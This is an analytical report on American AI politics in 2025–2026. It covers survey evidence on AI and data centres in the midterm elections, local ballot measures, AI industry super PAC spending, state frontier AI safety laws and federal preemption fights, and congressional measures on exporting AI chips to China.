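Neither party had won the public's trust on AI by September. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. He was unpopular on most subjects by then, so some of that disapproval was probably about him rather than AI.

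General worry about AI rose sharply in 2023 and then levelled off. Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. The lack of an increase by then suggests that Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not alarm many people, although Pew's question measures feelings about AI rather than demand for rules.

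Americans did become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the following year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Data centres had been "a practical non-issue" as late as 2025, according to *It was a data center election after all* (2026) in Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours building them.

### One percent or 56 percent

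Reports after the election differed widely on whether AI had affected people's votes. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, put the share of voters driven by AI at 1%, the lowest of all the options his firm had offered. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for regulation, reposted a headline in its *Tech Insider* (2026) that put the share of voters citing AI at 56%.

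The 56% matches the NBC News exit poll reported in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). In that poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Results from other surveys ranged from one extreme to the other, mostly depending on how the question was asked.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
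| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove the vote more than other listed issues | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centres are the most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll, election | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, after asking whether they mattered at all | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote | 33% |
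| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |

When people have to pick one issue, the shares can't add up to more than 100%. TrueDot offered 15 issues, so the average issue could get only about 7%, and an issue that every voter ranked second would get nothing. That limit doesn't apply to NBC's exit poll, where voters rated each issue separately. In that poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centres. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues.

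Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem is the hardest test of public concern about AI, because it suggests no answers and people have to think of AI before prices, immigration or the president. A quarter of Americans named pollution in answer to a slightly easier question a few months after Muskie's car emissions law passed. In the 2026 surveys that made people choose a single issue, AI and data centres were still at 3% or less.

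TrueDot's two higher figures come from an experiment. With funding from OpenAI, it surveyed 1,952 registered voters and randomly split them into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. That reduced the share to 33%. Many people apparently report some influence only when the question assumes there was some. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but random assignment makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

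Despite the large differences, the polls partly agree. NBC found that 23% of voters called the issue crucial, and the AP Voter Poll found that about a quarter did. The AP poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Most likely, a large minority cared a good deal about AI or data centres, but very few cared about them more than anything else.

None of these surveys measured how many people voted differently because of the issue, which is what a politician most needs to know. A lifelong Democrat can sincerely call data centres a crucial issue and still vote as before. But a small group of voters who switch can decide a close race. In Ohio's Senate election, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, by about 223,000 votes out of roughly 4.6 million.

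Suppose 3% of those voters, or 138,000 people, had switched from Husted to Brown over data centres. Each switch would have taken a vote from Husted and given one to Brown, so the margin would have moved by 276,000 votes, enough to explain Brown's victory. If only 1% had switched, the margin would have moved by 92,000, and Brown would have won without them. The difference between Cygnal's 1% and TrueDot's 3% could therefore matter a great deal, although many of the people counted in either poll's figure were probably voting Democratic anyway.

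Single-choice questions may also miss some of the anger about data centres. Reason points out that voters' main concern about data centres was electricity prices, and that more voters in NBC's October poll named the cost of living than any other issue. A voter angry about a power bill they blamed on a data centre would probably have chosen the cost of living.

AI was a low priority for voters, but they did not want AI companies left alone. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A new Congress would therefore risk little with most voters by regulating AI, though it might not lose many votes by doing nothing.

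### Voting against data centres

On 3 November, voters opposed data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to the election website Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Lundry, who ran a tracker of these votes, counted 47 measures in ten states and found that the restrictive side won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes.

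Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, collected signatures to challenge their council's decision to rezone 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. Support for restriction was lower where the measure was more abstract.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
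| Advisory votes on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary bans | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required a developer seeking a tax break to post a bond and passed with 87% of the vote. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. The rule there would have made large industrial projects go through a public hearing and an independent review, and about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted opposed it.

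This pattern is discouraging for supporters of frontier AI rules, because those rules would mostly require procedures such as testing and reporting. But only five of the measures were procedural, and without Harwood their average rises to 57%. Voters also could not tell from the wording of these measures that data centres were involved, whereas a federal bill on AI would probably have AI in its title.

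Many of the places that voted were atypical because they had a proposed data centre or organised opponents, and their 260,000 votes are a tiny part of the national electorate. The exit polls are more representative, and they also show broad opposition. In CBS News's exit poll, Lundry reports, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. In May, Gallup had found about seven in ten Americans opposed, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

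However, opposition to data centres depended heavily on how close they would be. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A frontier AI model isn't located near particular voters in the way a data centre is, so much of the local resistance may not carry over to rules on models.

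Concern about electricity bills is another reason for doubt. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of voters named higher bills as their main worry about data centres, compared with 15% for harms from AI, 15% for strain on the power grid and 13% for water use. In a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August, respondents explained their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% raised environmental harm and 15% raised quality-of-life concerns such as noise.

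Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued at the Newsweek event that wider anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw data centres. Buchanan's focus groups provide some support for this, as participants called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any particular effect of AI than about losing control over their lives. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who named the facilities themselves.

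A pollster could use an experiment to separate anger about AI from anger about electricity bills. The pollster would describe the same large building to everyone, including its noise, water use and effect on power prices, but tell a random half that it is an AI data centre and the rest that it is a factory. If both groups opposed the building equally, AI would have little to do with their opposition.

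If electricity bills are the main grievance, the president could make AI companies pay for their own power plants and leave their models unregulated. In the pivot model, that would resemble the modest executive order that gives legislators in the middle less reason to vote for stronger legislation.

### What AI money bought

The AI industry's political groups disagreed about regulation. Most of the industry's election money came from two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public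 First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's frontier AI law, finished second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

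Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the candidate it most wanted to stop, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose a deregulator. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost, which suggests that its money wasn't decisive either. The main effect may be on other state legislators, who now know that sponsoring an AI law can bring millions of dollars of attacks in a later race.

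Both networks were more cautious in the general election. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of federal records published five days before the vote. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Spending on candidates who are certain to win doesn't test a group's power over voters, but it may still buy the access to congressional officials that Kalla and Broockman found donors get.

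Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, the most they spent on any competitive general election race. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the overall results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

That verdict came from the other side of the spending fight. Fortune found that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, which counts against it. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safeguards, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. The simpler explanation is that voters were rejecting Republicans, whatever their backers thought about AI.

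*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI, so they can't have taught voters much about the dispute. For Leading the Future, that fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which business does best when voters aren't paying attention. The choice is odder for Public First, since the public agrees with its position. Its strategists may have concluded that other issues persuade more people, which would support the low estimates of AI's salience.

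### Campaigns against technology companies

Candidates were more willing to discuss technology. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads on what it calls tech accountability in 136 races for Congress or governor, with combined spending of about $60 million by some estimates. It counted such ads in 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. For 2020 to 2024, it found only two ads by Democrats and their allies that mentioned "Big Tech".

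Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would not have bought these ads unless polling showed they worked. This is a fair point, because campaigns test their messages. But the group campaigns for regulation, and it searched for broad terms such as "surveillance" and "kids online" as well as "data center". The search would count an ad about tax breaks for Amazon's founder, which has nothing to do with frontier models. According to Reason, operatives from both parties told the New York Post shortly before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly.

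The races below involved AI-related spending, an AI regulator, or a political attack on data centres or technology companies. They are not a random sample, and in the last one the attack failed.

| Race | AI or technology in the campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Bores, Public First for him | Bores lost to Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates for Graham | Graham lost to Andrews |
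| Ohio, Senate | Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" | Brown won by about five points |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centres | Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott |
| Colorado 8th District | Manny Rutinel had sponsored a broad state AI law | Rutinel beat Gabe Evans |
| Pennsylvania, House | Paige Cognetti's ads warned of big companies leaving a mess | Cognetti beat Rob Bresnahan |
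| Nebraska, Senate | An ad attacked Pete Ricketts over tax breaks for Meta | Ricketts won |

The Pennsylvania ad compared data centres to the industries that had once damaged the region, as Garekar (2026) describes in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*. Rutinel's victory matters because it puts someone with experience of writing AI law into Congress. It is weaker evidence of what voters wanted, because Evans was one of many Republicans in competitive districts to lose that night.

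### Did AI help the Democrats win?

The University of Massachusetts researchers suggest that the backlash against data centres and the Democratic victory were related, and that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with tough positions on data centres ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In August, a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had reportedly called data centres an "anchor" around Husted's neck. The memo is some of the better evidence that the Democrats' message hurt Republicans, who had no reason to overstate its effect in an internal document.

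Other evidence of a Democratic advantage is weaker. Climate Power, an environmental group, publicised a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a lead of 21 percentage points on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But voters in NBC's exit polls preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). The lead on data centres may only mean that people planning to vote Democratic also liked the party's position on that issue.

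Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found in an early count that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". The significance of that count depends on how many House Republicans were boosters to begin with. If 85% were, about 13 of any 15 chosen at random would be boosters. To test whether being a booster contributed to the losses, Newsweek would need to compare boosters and sceptics in districts that were equally close in the previous election.

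The economy is a strong rival explanation. CBS News (2026) found that most voters called inflation a hardship, as they had in 2024, and that more people's finances had got worse than two years earlier. Those voters favoured Democrats, which would have helped Democratic candidates whether or not they mentioned data centres. Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis of ad data that Reason cites.

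That comparison isn't conclusive either. Reason magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. Campaigns in difficult districts also buy more advertising than those in safe seats, and are likely to do worse whatever their ads are about. Reason still concluded that data centres were a major issue in the election, even though it is enthusiastic about building them.

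The industry's strongest argument is that the election was about prices, and the survey OpenAI paid for supports it. Lundry similarly called it an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see. The industry's opponents are right that it became unpopular and that its spending failed where it mattered most, but this is compatible with an election about prices. The backlash probably helped Democrats in a few close races, but there is no good evidence that it won them Congress, and even less that voters were demanding rules for frontier models.

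Republican legislators could draw opposite lessons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their community but voted Republican anyway. A senator from a safe state might conclude that supporting the industry carries no electoral risk, while one from a competitive state could see Husted's result as a warning.

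Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to Mamo. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen the governors' private polling. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. Neither governor had to take a position on how companies should test their models.

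## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

Between September 2025 and July 2026, three Democratic governors signed laws setting requirements for developers of frontier models: Gavin Newsom of California, Kathy Hochul of New York and JB Pritzker of Illinois. The administration and its allies in Congress spent much of that time trying to override state AI laws, but Congress had not passed a statute that did so by December 2026.

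### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires any developer above its computing and revenue thresholds to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to lower the risk, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it would respond to an emergency. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It normally has to send the state a confidential summary every three months of the risks from models it uses internally.

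California sets no standard that a framework has to meet. A company could write a weak framework, follow it and comply with the law. If it broke its own framework, the fine would be at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. The table is based on MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

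| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, most duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
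| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audit in Illinois is the biggest difference. TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements about safety without any national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, complained instead that an auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, and a model could still be dangerous even if the company did so (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

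### Public support and industry lobbying

In 2024 California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Polls by the AI Policy Institute, reported in The American Prospect, found 59% support for the bill in July and 65% in early August. Newsom vetoed it anyway, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for risky purposes.

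He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used their report to write a narrower bill. Legislators weakened that one too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including the following:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
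- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

Unions, parents' groups and Anthropic supported the resulting bill. Meta and OpenAI were among its largest opponents, according to GovTech, although Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it (KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill exempted small developers, which might also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. In Washington, by contrast, critics of state AI laws usually complain that the laws hurt small developers.

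The RAISE Act had even more support, with 84% of New Yorkers in favour and 8% opposed, according to Shelter's *NEW POLL* (2025). Shelter's firm conducted the survey, and he presented the result as a political opportunity for Hochul, so the question may have been worded to favour the bill. A group of parents also wrote to Hochul that testing and incident reports were "the bare minimum the public expects" (Tech Oversight, *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul*, 2025).

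The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it, which gave its opponents six more months. Industry groups that had failed to stop it in the legislature then lobbied her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). In December she proposed replacing the entire text with a near copy of California's law, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported.

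Hochul and Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, agreed on a compromise. It kept the 72-hour deadline and created a state office that can write further rules. But it dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and it cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Bores blamed industry pressure (Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure after NY Gov Hochul*). That is plausible, but Hochul may also have wanted New York's rules to match California's.

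In the historical cases, public alarm mostly made laws stricter. Here, public support may have helped a law pass, while the companies had more influence over what it required. One would expect this if many people like the idea of a safety law but few know or care whether the maximum fine is $1 million or $10 million.

The Illinois bill passed more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Laws in two other states would soon require OpenAI to do most of what the bill required, so the company had less to lose than in California. Illinois also adopted the audit requirement that California had removed the year before, which shows that a weak first law can make a stronger one easier to pass elsewhere.

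### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans in Congress had tried to stop such laws before any of the three governors signed one. In May 2025 House Republicans wrote a moratorium into Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions, but not general laws that treated AI like other technology. The House passed the whole bill 215–214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later admitted that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

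State officials of both parties objected. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May. In late June, 17 Republican governors did the same, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former Trump press secretary.

Under the Senate's budget rules, a bill that avoids the 60-vote requirement can't include provisions unrelated to the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium so that only states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have to suspend their AI laws.

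On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, which mattered to musicians in Nashville. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics expected companies to use that phrase in court against the laws Blackburn wanted to protect.

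Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The 99–1 vote greatly exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to lose, and a senator who voted for it would have annoyed governors and parents without saving it. The final House vote on Dubai Ports World exaggerated the opposition in a similar way.

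The amendment needed 51 votes. Democrats had 47, and three Republicans (Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson) had publicly opposed the moratorium, so one more Republican would have been enough. If every senator had believed the result depended on their vote, it might have been much closer to 51–49.

The moratorium's defeat still counts as a case of blocking, because the administration wanted the moratorium and lost in a chamber its own party controlled. But the moratorium mattered far less to Trump than passing his tax cuts by 4 July, and he did not threaten to veto the bill if it left the moratorium out. The pressure also seems to have come mostly from governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and the music industry, who already had laws or powers to defend. There is little sign that broad public outcry decided the outcome.

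### The defence bill and the executive order

Republicans tried again that autumn, and by 19 November they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered attaching it to the NDAA, and Trump publicly urged Congress to do so or to pass a separate bill. Attorneys general from both parties objected again. In early December Scalise conceded that the NDAA was not the right place, and negotiators left preemption out.

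Preemption had lost its procedural advantage, because the NDAA needs Democratic votes to pass the Senate. Private negotiations over the same annual bill had removed the hawks' ban on ZTE in 2018, and this time they kept preemption of state AI laws out.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that relied mainly on lawsuits and withholding federal money. He told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" AI laws, which would lose leftover money from a federal programme to build broadband networks. Other agencies were to look for ways to override state laws with federal rules.

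Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But a state can decide that a law isn't worth a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

The order did not stop the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. Both are Democrats, who may gain politically from defying Trump, so their signatures are weak evidence of how the order affected legislators in Republican states.

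Colorado did replace its 2024 AI law, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, not frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a much weaker version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits probably contributed, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the state had already postponed it.

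In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had already repealed the law that the commission used as its main example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

The Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Fifteen months earlier, Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets such images.

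Both disputes were about what AI systems produce or decide. The commission's theory is harder to apply to the frontier laws, because they require companies to disclose their safety practices and do not dictate how a model answers. New York also limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState thought this limit could help defend the law against a claim that it unlawfully regulated business in other states. By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling that settled the question.

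### The proposals of 2026

Only Congress could clearly override state AI laws, so the White House sent it recommendations in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

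Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the draft almost immediately, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those three areas are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, set rules for businesses that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy.

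On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective rules. A ten-day federal deadline for reporting incidents, for example, would replace California's 15-day deadline but not the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required faster reports but imposed smaller fines, somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Companies would also benefit much less from a floor, since they would still have to follow different state laws.

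### Whether state laws lead to a federal one

Supporters of state regulation often hope it will eventually lead to a federal law. A company that sells the same model everywhere may oppose regulation when no state has any, but prefer one national rule once several states have passed their own. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states with frontier laws have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. OpenAI told them that the states could create a "de facto national direction of travel".

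The car industry provides a precedent. In the 1960s California set the first emission standards for new cars, and other states began to consider their own. Carmakers had resisted federal standards but came to accept them to avoid many different state ones. In 1967 Congress barred every state except California from setting its own standards.

However, the first federal standards were largely copied from California's. The 90% cut came only in 1970, when public alarm was much greater. Carmakers seem to have accepted a federal rule because of state laws, but those laws did not make the rule strict.

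The pressure on AI developers may be weaker because the three states' laws are so similar. Suppose that complying with California's law costs a developer $10 million a year, and that New York and Illinois add only $1 million each because most of the work is the same. A federal law with California's duties and full preemption would reduce the developer's annual cost from $12 million to $10 million, which gives it little reason to drop its opposition to regulation. If each state instead required completely different work, the same federal law would reduce the cost from $30 million to $10 million.

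When state legislators copy one another's AI laws, regulation becomes more acceptable to companies and easier to pass in the next state. The copying also weakens the argument that only Congress can end the patchwork of state laws. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three laws are already a national standard in practice.

A more serious objection is that companies may get preemption without accepting much regulation in return. In the example, a moratorium with no federal duties would save the developer all $12 million, so it would prefer that to any federal rule. The 2025 moratorium came with no federal duties, and the White House later looked for other things to trade for preemption, such as children's online safety bills.

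Some developers are more willing to compromise. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that advances in AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington". OpenAI moved from opposing California's bill to supporting the one in Illinois. These companies might not back a strict federal law, but their positions make it harder for the rest of the industry to argue that such rules are unworkable.

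The best evidence for the hopeful view is how the offers in Congress changed. In 2025 Republicans proposed ten years of preemption with no new duties for developers. By June 2026 Obernolte was offering three years and duties on catastrophic risk, and by November Trahan wanted to let stricter state laws stand. States that refused to give up their laws forced supporters of preemption to concede more. The Democrats' election victory did too, though, and the two effects can't be separated from this sequence alone.

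State laws can also make a federal law harder to pass, as they did on data privacy. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's, which neither California nor New York requires. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive law on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026)). State officials may want Congress to act but still oppose any bill that would stop them from enforcing stricter rules.

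## Export controls on AI chips in Congress

In December 2025, negotiators left both preemption of state AI laws and a limit on selling AI chips to China out of the defence bill. The White House and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, had lobbied against the limit. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three other chip measures into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The best current test of the security hawks' strength is whether these measures become law and how much they restrict Trump.

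### Selling to China again

In April 2025 the administration said it would ban Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fall just below earlier export limits. It reversed that decision within months. In December it also agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). White House adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. The Treasury would also collect a 25% tariff on the chips.

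Under a January 2026 Commerce Department rule, officials would consider H200 licences case by case, and total shipments to China could not exceed half of the chip's American sales. Khawam estimates that cap at nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year, so sales up to the cap would have roughly tripled China's new supply. Exporters had to certify that their customers would keep the chips from the Chinese military, but researchers at CNAS doubted that anyone could verify this once the chips were in China.

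### The GAIN AI Act

Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the previous year's NDAA (Congressional Record (2025)). It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Microsoft and Amazon supported it, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. They are bootleggers in Yandle's sense, because they buy huge numbers of these chips and would have had priority over buyers in those countries.

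Critics thought the bill had little to do with security. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* called it protectionism and said American buyers did not face the shortage it was meant to address. Nvidia likewise said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones.

Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure in September 2025, as Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported, but the Senate passed it as part of its defence bill. White House officials then pressed members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). The House's defence bill did not contain the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. In 2018, negotiators had also left out the ZTE ban that hawks supported.

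Security hawks did make some gains. Negotiators were expected to keep a separate measure restricting American investment in Chinese technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Banks also says the Commerce Department put the core principles of GAIN AI into its January rule, but he had an interest in claiming a success, and the same rule opened the way for H200 sales.

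### How the three measures work

**The AI OVERWATCH Act** sorts data-centre chips mainly by a score called total processing performance. The score multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, as introduced in April 2026, sets two thresholds for a chip's performance score, 4,800 and 21,000. Nvidia's H200 falls between them, so the Commerce Department could license a sale to China only after giving two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice. The department would have to name the buyer and certify that the sale would not help China's military or reduce the supply for Americans. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can score around 36,000, and the department would have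 to refuse all licences for those.

The sponsors wanted to stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 for Chinese customers. Their proposal would therefore also ban any data-centre chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and scored at least 4,800, including a new chip with a score of 20,000.

| Chip | January 2026 rule | Version for the defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and similar | Sales to China barred | Barred by law for at least 18 months |
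| H200 and similar | Licences case by case | Licences only after 30 days' notice to Congress |

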